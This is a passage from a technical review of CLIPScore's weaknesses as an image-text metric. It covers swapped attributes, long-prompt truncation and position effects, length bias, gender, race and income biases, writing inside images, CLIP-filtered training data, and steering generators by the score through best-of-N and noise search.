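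*β-CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can match a region of an image with the right one of 11 similar descriptions. On the hardest version of this task, CLIP scored 12.0%, where guessing would get 9%. The paper's own model, which learned from whole captions, sentences and phrases together, reached 30.9%, and FG-CLIP, which trained on region descriptions and hard negatives, reached 46.1%.

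Swapped attributes are the hardest case. The 22 models had group scores between 17.2% and 52.4% when CompoSET changed the colour of one object, but 21 of them scored 5.8% or less when two objects exchanged colours. Delisle and Perona take this as a sign that the models systematically prefer the wrong pairing, but a matching effect near zero would produce equally low scores. The exception, DreamLIP, scored 18.6%. It was trained on detailed descriptions of its images, with several shorter captions taken from each description.

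Processing the encoders' output differently helps only a little. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) raised a SigLIP 2 model's group score on Winoground from 10.75% to 13.75%, still below chance.

Models that process the image and the text together can do far better. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reached 66.0% on Winoground by giving a vision-language model structured information about the scene, without retraining it. Delisle and Perona had such models choose between two images or two captions at a time on 200 of CompoSET's pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 42.5%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 got 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%, no better than SigLIP 2 did on the full set. Anyone replacing CLIPScore with a vision-language model for prompts that depend on word order should first test that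 model on pairs with swapped words.

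## What happens with long prompts?

Long prompts distort CLIPScore in three ways. Text beyond the 77-token limit never reaches the text encoder, earlier words within the limit tend to count for more than later ones, and texts that name more things tend to score higher.

### The end of the prompt goes missing

CLIP's limit of 77 tokens includes a marker at each end of the text, which leaves 75 tokens for the prompt, or about 65 words of English. This prompt is too long:

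> A small kitchen in an old stone house, early in the morning. Sunlight comes through a window above the sink and falls on a long wooden table. On the table are a blue jug, three brown eggs in a bowl, half a loaf of bread and an open newspaper. Copper pans hang from a beam, and a red coat hangs on the door. The floor is made of black and white tiles. A grey cat is asleep under the table.

If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the prompt has 90 tokens and the text encoder can process it only as far as "The floor is made". If a program cuts off the rest, an image gets the same score whether the last sentence mentions a grey cat, a crocodile or neither. An image without the cat isn't penalized, and may even score slightly higher than one with it, because the shortened text doesn't mention a cat.

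Many test prompts are too short for this to matter. Those in GenAI-Bench average 14.8 tokens, according to *Progressive Prompt Detailing for Improved Alignment in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), which had a language model expand them but aimed for about 50 words so that they would still fit. Detailed descriptions are another matter. *Clipstral* reports how many texts each model had to cut in several collections, including DOCCI, which has detailed descriptions of photographs, and two collections of described videos:

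| Model | Limit in tokens | DOCCI | PVD videos | ActivityNet videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 77 | 95.5% | 21.7% | 16.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 64 | 98.7% | 35.1% | 24.8% |
| PE-Core-L | 32 | 100% | 91.4% | 87.2% |

OpenAI's CLIP isn't in this comparison, but it has the same limit as MetaCLIP 2, so it should truncate a similar share of English texts. On COCO and Flickr30k, no model truncated more than 1.6% of the texts. The table also shows that a newer backbone can have a lower limit than OpenAI's CLIP.

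In the same paper's test of small details, the captions differ in one detail, and cutting them off before that detail can leave several of them identical. PE-Core-L had to shorten every caption. Even when given a close-up of the relevant detail, it chose the right caption only 36.6% of the time, compared with 36.0% for guessing. The other 13 models scored between 54% and 68%. Truncation is probably the main reason for the difference.

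Prompts for image generators can be far longer than CLIP's limit. *TIT-Score* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used 13 generators to make images from 200 prompts averaging over 250 words. CLIP can process only about the first quarter of a prompt that long. People compared pairs of images made from the same prompt, giving 12,832 judgments without ties. CLIPScore agreed with 48.5% of them, no better than chance. But VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model, agreed with only 58.2%, so these prompts are hard to judge even without CLIP's limit.

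### Is the real limit 20 tokens?

Many papers say that CLIP effectively uses only about 20 tokens. The figure comes from *Long-CLIP* (2024), in which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected 200 similar photographs of busy city streets and had GPT-4V describe each in about 100 words. They then searched for each photograph using more and more of its description. Beyond 20 tokens, the share of searches that ranked the right photograph first rose only slowly.

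Their explanation involves position embeddings, the lists of numbers the text encoder uses to represent each token's position in the text. CLIP learns a separate list for each of its 77 positions. Most of its training texts were short, so the lists for later positions got little training.

The later text did contain useful information, since the same paper's modified model, Long-CLIP, kept improving as the descriptions got longer. CLIP found the right photograph for only 46% of the descriptions, so it also had plenty of room to improve.

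Words after the 20th token still change the text embedding, and therefore the score, despite the plateau in search results. The descriptions also put the most useful information first, which may contribute to the plateau. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that long captions typically open with a one-sentence summary, so later sentences have less to add.

To separate the effect of position from that of content, Lavoie and colleagues took the first two sentences of DOCCI's descriptions, about 47 tokens on average, and put "This is a photo." in front of them one to five times. This moved the useful content later in the text without changing it. Search results got worse with all four models, including OpenAI's CLIP, and most of all with SigLIP and SigLIP2. Five copies of the sentence take up 25 tokens, so some of the longer descriptions would no longer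 have fitted, and truncation probably explains part of the loss in that case. But one or two copies were enough to make the SigLIP models' results much worse.

Swapping the two sentences, which adds no text, also worsened every model's results, by as much as 8.5 percentage points for SigLIP2. Position matters, but there is no sharp cut-off at 20 tokens. CLIPScore therefore probably gives a detail less weight near the end of a prompt than at the beginning, and rearranging the sentences can change the score.

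### Why longer texts can score higher

Ahmadi and Agrawal tested the effect of naming more objects on 19,412 COCO photographs, each with at least three labelled objects. They wrote three captions per photograph, such as "There is a person", "There is a person and a sports ball" and "There is a person, a sports ball and a baseball bat". All three are true. The scores, again rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose with each object:

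| Objects named | CLIPScore | CLIPScore with the words shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.449 | 0.445 |
| Two | 0.512 | 0.499 |
| Three | 0.561 | 0.540 |

Scrambled captions with three objects scored higher on average than proper sentences with two. Scores from UMIC, the metric trained to reject altered captions, hardly changed with the number of objects (0.205, 0.212 and 0.195).

This partly reflects CLIP's training, which rewards specific texts. A caption that names three objects fits fewer other photographs than a caption that names one. A program can therefore raise its CLIPScore by listing more of what is in the picture, even when users don't want a list.

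The added content matters more for the score than the number of words. Padding a caption with "This is a photo." makes it longer without making it more specific. Even true details don't always raise the score. When Lavoie and colleagues scored DOCCI's descriptions with Long-CLIP, the opening summaries alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.320 with their photographs, while the full descriptions had 0.308.

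Image generators make more mistakes when a prompt asks for more. For *LongT2IBench*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) had people check about 14,000 images made from long prompts and record which of the prompt's objects, attributes and relations each image showed. The share of correct elements gradually fell as the prompts grew from 30–50 words to more than 110, so a good metric should, on average, give lower scores to images made from longer prompts.

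Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, measured how four metrics react to length. They used COCO captions as prompts, leaving out those that mention people, and scored 11,525 images from each of four generators as well as the original photographs. They counted the words in each prompt, excluding very common ones such as "the", and computed Spearman correlations between this count and the scores. VPEval is another question-based metric, which also uses an object detector and a program that reads text in images:

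| Source of images | CLIPScore | TIFA | VPEval | DSG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs | 0.29 | −0.45 | −0.76 | −0.74 |
| GLIDE | −0.10 | −0.66 | −0.72 | −0.77 |
| Diffusion model using CLIP embeddings | 0.28 | −0.70 | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Latent diffusion model, version 1 | 0.50 | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.91 |
| Latent diffusion model, version 2 | 0.42 | −0.66 | −0.69 | −0.84 |

The question-based scores fell as prompts got longer for every source, while CLIPScore rose for all but GLIDE. For CLIPScore, only the correlations of 0.50 and 0.42 were statistically significant.

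That is odd, because with 11,525 images even a correlation of 0.05 would be significant. Ross and colleagues probably first averaged the scores of all prompts with the same length, which would leave a few dozen data points at most. If so, the table describes trends in averages, and length predicts the score of a single image much less well than a figure like −0.94 suggests.

The row for real photographs helps separate the generators' mistakes from errors in the metrics. People wrote the captions for these photographs, so no generator could have left anything out, yet the question-based scores still fell steeply as the captions got longer. Some of that fall must come from the metrics, for example because longer captions produce harder questions. Question-based metrics therefore probably make the problems with long prompts look worse than they are, and CLIPScore probably hides them.

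Generated images can also have a higher average CLIPScore than real photographs. Photographs averaged 30.6 with their own captions (on the scale that multiplies by 100), while three of the four generators averaged 31.7, 31.2 and 31.0. The highest score went to the generator that uses CLIP embeddings. It also scored above the photographs on the question-based metrics, but the other two did not. Ross and colleagues suggest that photographs score lower because they show richer and busier scenes. Whatever the cause, a higher CLIPScore than real photographs is not evidence that a generator's images fit their prompts better than photographs fit their captions.

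### Shortening the text

The simplest remedy for the token limit is to shorten the prompt before scoring. Urbanek, Bordes and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* for Densely Captioned Images, a collection of 7,805 photographs. People described each photograph as a whole and region by region, in an average of 1,111 words, or 1,279 CLIP tokens. The language model Llama 2 then summarised the descriptions repeatedly until they fitted within the limit.

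A single summary can't include every detail, so the collection has about 11 per photograph, averaging 49 tokens each. Together they cover more of the picture, but Urbanek and colleagues warn that they can still omit details or mix up what refers to what. This is a serious drawback when grading an image generator, because an image can't lose points for missing a detail that the summary left out. Short prompts avoid this problem because they don't need to be summarized.

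### Stretching CLIP's limit

Long-CLIP raises CLIP's text limit from 77 to 248 tokens. It keeps the first 20 position embeddings, which are well trained, and stretches the other 57 over four times as many positions, filling the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring embeddings. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about a million images with long captions. They also matched a simplified version of each image embedding with a short summary so that the model could still handle short text.

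Without these precautions, stretching all the positions equally and training only on long captions lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from 68.4% to 55.1%. Long-CLIP reached 66.8%, a loss of only 1.6 points on single labels. Leaving the first 20 positions unchanged accounted for most of the difference, since this step alone gave 65.6%.

On short captions, Long-CLIP is better than CLIP. The table shows how often ViT-B/16 versions of several models ranked a correct result first. Urban1k is a larger version of the street-scene collection, with captions of about 107 words:

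| Model | Urban1k, caption to image | COCO, caption to image | COCO, image to caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 53.4% | 32.7% | 51.8% |
| Long-CLIP | 79.5% | 40.4% | 57.6% |
| TULIP | 86.6% | 40.7% | 56.8% |
| DeBias-CLIP | 93.0% | 43.0% | 61.3% |
| β-CLIP, softmax version | 89.0% | 34.0% | 46.0% |
| β-CLIP, sigmoid version | 91.8% | 39.8% | 54.0% |

TULIP encodes the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions. Whether β-CLIP, by Zohra and colleagues, gets worse at handling short text depends on the training loss. The version trained with a softmax loss, which scores possible matches relative to each other, became worse than CLIP at finding short captions, but the version trained with a sigmoid loss, which scores each pair separately, did not.

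A model with a higher limit may still not use the whole text equally well. On DOCCI, Lavoie and colleagues found that Long-CLIP's accuracy fell by 9.7 points when they swapped the first and fourth sentences, and by 17.1 points when they removed the first. Long-CLIP's training captions open with a summary, so it could learn to match images while making little use of the rest. Their model, DeBias-CLIP, has the same architecture but also trains on randomly chosen sentences without the summary, placed at varying positions. Swapping the sentences lowered its accuracy by only 3.5 points.

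These results all measure search performance and may not carry over to grading. In CapArena, the test with detailed captions, a CLIPScore built on a model for longer text still matched human judgments poorly. Anyone switching to one of these models should first check its scores against human judgments, and should not compare them with ordinary CLIPScores.

### Encoders made for long text

Some newer models are built to process long text. *Clipstral* has no fixed limit on text length, and Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 accepts 8,192 tokens. On DOCCI, they ranked a correct result first 92.7% and 94.7% of the time, respectively, averaged over text-to-image and image-to-text search. On ImageNet, where the texts are short labels, *Clipstral* scored 82.3%, about 3 points behind the best model, but EmbeddingGemma 2 scored only 73.2%.

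MetaCLIP 2's larger version had to truncate 95.5% of DOCCI's captions and still got 80.9% on the same searches. The beginning of a description is usually enough to identify a photograph among thousands. Checking whether a generated image shows everything in its prompt also requires the end, so a model can do well on searches even when truncation makes it worse at this check.

### Scoring each sentence separately

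A program can also keep the original CLIP, split the prompt into sentences and average their scores. The sentence about the cat in the kitchen prompt then gets its own score. A one-sentence prompt still gets its ordinary CLIPScore.

Averaging the sentences' embeddings instead gives nearly the same metric. The average of the cosines equals the image's cosine with the averaged embedding, times that embedding's length. The length depends only on the prompt, so both methods rank images for the same prompt in the same order, as long as no cosine is negative. Based on other research, Urbanek and colleagues expected averaged embeddings to work poorly for long descriptions, but they did not test this.

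Splitting worked badly in the earlier test on long captions because averaging doesn't reward a caption for covering more of the picture. This doesn't matter when several images share a prompt, since each has to match the same sentences. But a single failure has little effect on the average. If a missing cat lowers one of six cosines from 0.28 to 0.20, the average falls by only 0.013. Reporting the lowest sentence score as well would make such a failure easier to spot, although some sentences score low even for a perfect image.

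Splitting also removes context. On its own, "It is asleep under the table" doesn't mention a cat, and CLIP can't check whether two sentences refer to the same object. A language model could rewrite each sentence to make sense alone, but the rewriting could introduce errors too.

For very long prompts, Wang and colleagues don't use CLIP. A vision-language model describes the image in words, and a second model compares this description with the prompt. On the researchers' own test, the method agreed with about 66.5% of people's choices when a large language model made the comparison, 18 percentage points more than CLIPScore.

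## What does the score inherit from CLIP's training data?

CLIPScore depends on which English texts accompanied which images in the 400 million web pairs that OpenAI used to train CLIP. Radford and colleagues describe the pairs as unfiltered and uncurated, and say that CLIP models learn many social biases from them.

Rare subjects are a problem because mistakes about them hardly affect the training loss. If very few training captions mention a particular festival, for example, CLIP's scores for pictures of it depend mostly on what else those pictures resemble.

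Lopsided data also distort the score, even for common subjects. Suppose that "woman" occurs in 5% of all captions but in 20% of the captions for photographs with a nurse's uniform, while "man" occurs in 5% of all captions and 3% of these. If CLIP treats a caption roughly as the sum of its words, the uniform alone makes "woman" four times as likely as usual and "man" only 0.6 times as likely. With a scaling factor of 100, this raises the cosine similarity of "a woman who is a nurse" by 0.019 relative to "a man who is a nurse", whoever is in the photograph. If the photograph shows a man, the visible signs of his gender have to outweigh that difference for the correct caption to score higher.

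### People

OpenAI researchers looked for such associations soon after CLIP's release. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, had ViT-L/14 classify 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces with labels for race, gender and age. The model could choose among 14 labels for people (men and women of seven races), four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The table shows how often it chose a label from the last two groups:

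| Race in FairFace | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

For about one in seven photographs of Black people, a non-human label had a higher cosine than every label for a person. By contrast, CLIP assigned crime-related labels most often to photographs of White and Indian people, and more often to men (16.5%) than to women (9.8%).

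The results depend on the list of labels. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child", the share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a non-human or crime-related label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share for people in their thirties hardly changed. The audit shows which of several texts CLIP ranks highest for a face, but not how high a CLIPScore an offensive caption would get or how often a captioning program would write one.

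Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, tested CLIPScore itself. They collected 92,049 images of people, covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 kinds of object. Each image had two captions that differed only in the person's gender, such as "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist". For each profession, activity and object, they compared how often CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score in images of women and in images of men.

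The two rates differed significantly for 54.9% of these concepts, compared with about 5% expected by chance. CLIPScore was more accurate for women with "makeup artist" and "washing", and for men with "miner" and "basketball". A significant difference can still be small, so the 54.9% doesn't measure how often the score gets a person's gender wrong.

The bias can hide real improvements. Qiu and colleagues corrected captions in which the captioning model FIBER had confused "man" and "woman". On COCO, the corrections raised CIDEr (multiplied by 100) from 132.2 to 147.0, but CLIPScore went from 76.3 to 76.2. On the researchers' own images, the uncorrected caption got the higher CLIPScore 53.7% of the time. Training FIBER to raise its CLIPScore also increased its gender errors on those images from 6.3% to 6.8%. On COCO, gender errors rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, well within the margin of error.

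The proposed remedy is to add CIDEr to CLIPScore, after which no concept showed a significant difference. The test almost guarantees this result, because the reference caption always contains the right gender and CIDEr therefore always scores the right caption higher, by 0.28 in one example. When CLIPScore scores the wrong caption higher, the gap is typically much smaller (0.03 in another example), so the right caption gets the higher total even though CLIPScore is as biased as before. The remedy also can't be used for most generated images, because they have no reference captions.

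### Homes, cultures and streets

Household photographs show a similar gap by income. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, used Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of everyday things in homes in 63 countries. They compared each photograph with a sentence naming its subject, such as "This is a photo of a toilet", and averaged the cosines for four income groups of roughly equal size:

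| Monthly income, adjusted for prices | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14, trained on LAION |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| $195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| $694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| $2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

The gap between the poorest and richest groups is 0.023 for ViT-B/32, and larger backbones don't close it. On a scale that multiplies by 100, 0.023 is 2.3 points, about three times the gap between Stable Diffusion 3 and 1.5 in Zhang and Wan's comparison.

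Part of the gap comes from the labels. In poor homes, people may use grass, leaves or newspaper as toilet paper, and a photograph of a newspaper looks less like "toilet paper" than a photograph of a roll. When Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP to search for this topic, it found 86.5% of the photographs from the richest group and 7.3% from the poorest. A person who knew how the household used the newspaper would accept the label, but CLIP is given only the picture and was trained mostly on captions about other homes.

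Other vision models have the same weakness. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found that the performance of ViT-B/32 on Dollar Street fell by 25.7% from high to low incomes, and that most of the other architectures and training methods it tested had comparable drops. Using CLIPScore to pick the best of several generated images of a kitchen therefore probably favours kitchens that look like those in richer homes, though neither study tested this directly.

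A flag or a typical colour scheme can make an image fit a country's name without making it accurate. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) had five image-editing models change pictures five times in a row to represent, for example, a traditional house in Korea. Seventeen people from the six countries in the study rated pictures of their own country for image quality and cultural representation. The average of the two ratings fell by 44.2% over the five edits, while CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2. The correlation between CLIPScore and the ratings was 0.42.

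Those CLIPScores are on an unusual scale, since the original formula can't exceed 2.5. A breakdown in the same paper, on another scale, shows an average rise of only 0.7%, so it is safer to say CLIPScore stayed roughly flat. This is compatible with a positive correlation if, at any one stage, the better-rated images tended to have higher CLIPScores.

The 44.2% decline also reflects more than cultural damage, because half of the rating is for image quality, which CLIPScore was never meant to measure. An automatic measure of visual appeal fell along with the ratings (correlation 0.78). Four of the five editors accounted for nearly all of the decline, while ratings for the fifth, Stable Diffusion 3.5, fell by only about 3%. Still, the other four often added flags or changed the palette instead of getting the clothes and buildings right, and such changes can be expected to keep a CLIPScore up.

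*Exposing Blindspots* also tried a question-based metric that looks up background information in Wikipedia. It reports that this metric matched people's choice of the best of four images 73.8% of the time and their choice of the worst 83.7%. The paper's figures for individual models and countries are lower, averaging about 48% for the best image and 67% for the worst, but still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

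Smaller places are harder still, because few captions name an ordinary street. CLIP can connect a name with an appearance if the web has enough captioned examples. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, ViT-L/14 picked the right name from a list of 100 for 59.2% of celebrity photographs. In *GeoFidelity-Bench*, Tan (2026) had six generators make four images for each of 112 street blocks in 25 cities, using prompts that named the street and neighbourhood. He then scored the same images with ViT-B/32 against texts that named the wrong street, the wrong neighbourhood or both.

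Changing both names lowered the average cosine by only 0.0047. At the optimum of CLIP's loss, a difference of this size would make the correct text about 1.6 times as likely as the altered one. The altered text scored at least as high as the correct one for 35% to 42% of the sets of four images, depending on which names were wrong. CLIPScore was also almost uncorrelated with whether an image resembled real photographs of its block more than photographs of other places (rank correlation 0.04).

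CLIP may not be the only cause of this. The generated images were hardly more similar to the requested block than to another block in the same city (0.451 compared with 0.449, measured with a different vision model), so they contained little that CLIP could use to tell the blocks apart. Real photographs were clearly more similar to their own block (0.734 compared with 0.557). Scoring the real photographs against right and wrong neighbourhood names would show whether CLIP can tell neighbourhoods apart.

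### Captions in other languages

OpenAI's CLIP is a poor choice for captions in languages other than English, but it is fairly easy to replace. The multilingual study by Gomes and colleagues found that, on English captions, a multilingual CLIP model from LAION did about as well as the best English-only one. On the rated captions in VICR, for example, their rank correlations with human ratings were 67.6 and 67.4. Both models are large and were trained on 5 billion image-text pairs, so supporting more languages apparently reduced accuracy in English very little.

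To test the score in other languages, Gomes and colleagues took English captions that people had rated, machine-translated them into nine languages, including Chinese, Russian and Korean, and discarded poor translations. They also trained the LAION model further on multilingual captions and human ratings, which improved its agreement with people in every language. On average, the retrained model did better without reference captions than the original model did with them.

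The translated captions kept the ratings that people had given to the English versions. This is a sensible way to get data, but it tests whether the score still agrees with those ratings after translation, not whether it works for what people elsewhere photograph and write about. Gomes and colleagues therefore added two collections with captions written in several languages, and one of these collections also has pictures chosen to reflect different cultures. Both collections test whether the score is higher for a true statement than for a false one, which is easier than grading captions by quality.

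### Writing inside the picture

Web images often contain writing, and their captions often repeat it, as with book covers, posters and advertisements. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on the nearly 2 billion images of LAION-2B, the English part of the LAION-5B collection, and found writing in 54.6% of them. In about a third of all image-caption pairs, the caption shared at least one word with the writing in the image.

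A model trained on such pairs can match an image with its caption by recognising the words, without using the rest of the picture. To measure how much this contributes to the score, Lin and colleagues erased writing from images and filled the gaps with the surrounding colours. As a control, they erased other areas instead, using the positions of writing in other images. The average cosines with the unchanged captions, from OpenAI's ViT-B/32, were:

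| What they erased | Writing | Other areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| Only words that also occur in the caption | 0.299 | 0.334 |
| All writing | 0.297 | 0.326 |

Erasing the words in an image that also appeared in its caption lowered the score by 0.035 more than erasing other areas. The effect is probably smaller for ordinary images, because every pair in LAION-2B had passed a filter based on CLIP scores, and some presumably passed only because of the writing in the image. Writing that is unrelated to the caption, as watermarks usually are, can lower the score.

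In a more extreme test, Lin and colleagues printed single words on plain backgrounds and compared each image with its word. The average cosine was 0.317, as high as for many good photographs. So a white page with the word "dog" may score about as well for "dog" as a photograph of a dog, which matters if a generator learns to write its prompt into the image. People can also exploit the effect with a typographic attack, adding a written word to a scene so that CLIP misclassifies it.

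Training on images without writing greatly reduces the effect. Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 107 million pairs of such images and their captions, and its average cosine for printed words was only 0.163. It recognised 52.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which had learned from about four times as many pairs. With 12 million pairs each, a model trained on images without writing recognised more ImageNet photographs (37.0%) than one trained on a random selection (31.4%).

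The drawback is that some prompts ask for writing in the image. In a related test with the model BLIP, training without such images reduced the success rate of searches for pictures with relevant writing from 56.3% to 31.8%. If the backbone ignores written words, they can't distort the score, but the score also can't reflect whether a shop sign has the wording the prompt asked for.

### Diagrams

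A diagram's meaning depends largely on which boxes its arrows connect, and web captions seldom describe these connections. In *DiagramEval*, Liang and You (2025) had three language models draw diagrams for 361 research papers. They computed CLIPScore with a SigLIP backbone and also directly measured how many of the original diagram's text elements and connections each generated diagram reproduced.

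CLIPScore was higher when models reproduced the diagram's text elements better, but it was almost unrelated to how well they reproduced the connections. Llama 4 Maverick had the best CLIPScore against a description of the original diagram (0.696, compared with 0.621 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet), although Claude reproduced the connections better (0.242 compared with 0.201 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Removing all connections from a diagram lowered its CLIPScore, but changing the layout from vertical to horizontal could make up for part of the loss. Some sensitivity to layout is reasonable, because the texts Liang and You used described the layout. But a diagram with missing arrows is still wrong even if its layout fits the description better, so CLIPScore is a poor way to check whether a diagram is correct.

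### CLIP scores choose the data for newer models

Many newer models learned from datasets that OpenAI's CLIP had filtered. The builders of these datasets download images and their accompanying texts from the web, compute CLIP's cosine similarity for each pair and discard all pairs below a threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports a threshold of 0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B. DataComp, a benchmark for building such datasets, kept the 30% of its pairs with the highest similarity, which meant a threshold of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 or 0.243 with ViT-L/14.

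Hong and colleagues repeated DataComp's filtering on 12.8 million pairs and checked what was left. The filter kept 48% of pairs with English texts but only 30% of all pairs, so the English share of the texts rose from about 36% to 57%. It generally removed a larger share of pairs from websites in non-Western countries than from Western ones, and it kept texts with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" less often than texts with other identity terms. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website.

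Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate gender in photographs with a single face. There were 42% more images of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. They call this exclusion amplification, because an already underrepresented group loses a larger share of its images. But the pattern doesn't hold for every group. When they estimated race with CLIP's own embeddings, images of Black people passed most often and images of Asian people least often, while White people made up the majority both before and after filtering.

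These correlations use attributes that software estimated, sometimes wrongly. Image descriptions are also better on some websites than on others, which would produce different pass rates even with an unbiased filter. Whatever the cause, the filtered collection differs from the web in these ways, and this affects what models trained on it learn.

One of those models is OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that was trained on LAION-2B and is often used as an alternative backbone. In Lin and colleagues' test with printed words, its average cosine was 0.368, higher than the 0.317 of OpenAI's model. LAION-2B's CLIP filter is a plausible reason. In CC12M, a collection filtered without CLIP, only 6% of caption words also appear in the image, compared with 15% in LAION-2B. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the comparison only suggests this explanation. But when OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP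 agree, their scores are clearly not independent evidence.

### Do generators that use CLIP have an advantage?

Image generators can depend on CLIP through their training data and their text encoder. Stable Diffusion learned to match images to text from LAION's filtered pairs, all of which CLIP had scored highly. Some generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, also use a CLIP text encoder to process the prompt. If that encoder gives two prompts nearly the same embedding, the generator may confuse them, and a CLIPScore computed with the same encoder can hardly detect the mistake.

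Both connections could raise a generator's CLIPScore relative to its real quality, but the evidence that they do is weak. The generator with the highest CLIPScore in Ross and colleagues' comparison uses CLIP embeddings, but it also did well on question-based metrics, so it may have scored highest because it followed its prompts well. The generators also differed in many other ways.

A proper test of whether CLIPScore favours generators that contain CLIP would be to train two generators on the same data, one with a CLIP text encoder and one with an unrelated encoder, and compare their CLIPScores with human ratings. If the CLIP-based generator had a higher CLIPScore even though people rated the two equally, the metric would favour it. Until someone shows how large any advantage is, a small CLIPScore lead for a generator that contains CLIP is worth checking with a different kind of metric.

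### Does balanced data help?

Changing the backbone helps with some of these problems, such as captions in other languages, but not with the income gap. Another option is to change the training data. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models to test the effect of balancing the data so that men and women appear equally often and gender no longer predicts occupation.

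One measure was whether a model leans towards "man" or "woman" for images that give no reason to choose either. Balancing the training data reduced this tendency, and using balanced data for only the last 10% of training still had a large effect. Adding more data without balancing it made little difference.

Links between gender and occupation were harder to remove. They weakened gradually as the model trained longer on balanced data, whether early or late in training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried to remove indirect links. For example, a model may associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines mostly appear with men in other pictures. Balancing many related concepts too further reduced the general preference for one gender, but it left the links with occupations stronger than simple balancing did, probably because the program couldn't satisfy so many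 conditions at once.

Balancing tended to improve classification but harm searches between images and captions, which are closer to what CLIPScore does. With the newer SigLIP design and better data, the harm disappeared, and recall at 5 for finding COCO captions rose from 86% to 87%. Part of improving the data, however, was removing pairs with low similarity scores, the same kind of filter that Hong and colleagues found to be uneven. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is useful but not sufficient for fair behaviour. They didn't test whether a balanced model's scores agree better with human ratings, so anyone who uses one as a backbone would need to check this separately for the groups that matter.

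## What happens when a generator is steered by the score?

A program can use CLIPScore to steer a generator by picking the highest-scoring of several finished images, searching for starting noise that leads to a high score, pushing each image towards a higher score during generation, or training the generator with the score as a reward. Each method generally optimizes the score more strongly than the one before. Stronger optimization raises scores further, but more of the rise comes from CLIP's mistakes and less from better images, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

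### Picking the best of N images

OpenAI used the mildest method for its first DALL-E, generating 512 images per caption and using CLIP to select which to show (Ramesh, Pavlov et al., *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, 2021). On COCO captions, FID improved clearly as the number of candidates rose to 32, and more slowly after that.

People saw more improvement in how well CLIP-selected images matched their captions than in how realistic they looked. When Nichol and colleagues compared DALL-E with their own generator, GLIDE, selecting DALL-E's images with CLIP raised the share of comparisons it won on caption match from 17% to 29%, but on photorealism only from 9% to 11%.

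Each extra image adds less to the highest score. Riise and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts and found that the highest score grows with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Choosing from 390 images raised the average CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.80, or about 0.01 per doubling.

Choosing the highest-scoring of N finished images also limits the damage from CLIP's errors. Only images the generator produces can be chosen, so no kind of image can become more than N times as common as before. If CLIP scored one image in a million far too high, picking the best of 512 would select such an image for at most about one prompt in 2,000.

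This limit doesn't help with mistakes the generator makes all the time. In Riise and colleagues' tests, picking the best of 195 images by CLIPScore raised an automatic measure of correct textures from 0.61 to 0.70, but the measure of correct spatial relations stayed at 0.26. Picking with the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision instead raised the spatial measure to 0.36.

### Searching for better noise

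Most of the generators in this section are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. If the steps add no randomness, the starting noise determines the finished image. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, therefore searched for starting noise that leads to high-scoring images.

The simplest method tries many random starting noises and keeps the best result, which is the same as picking the best of N images. Another starts from one noise, tries a few others close to it, moves to the best of these and repeats. A third adds fresh noise to partly finished images, removes it again and keeps the most promising versions.

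With the generator FLUX.1-dev and enough compute for 96 images per prompt, random search reached a CLIPScore of 0.82. The two methods that build on earlier results reached 0.81, although in principle they could push the score higher than random search. Ma and colleagues explain that these two methods stay close to where they start.

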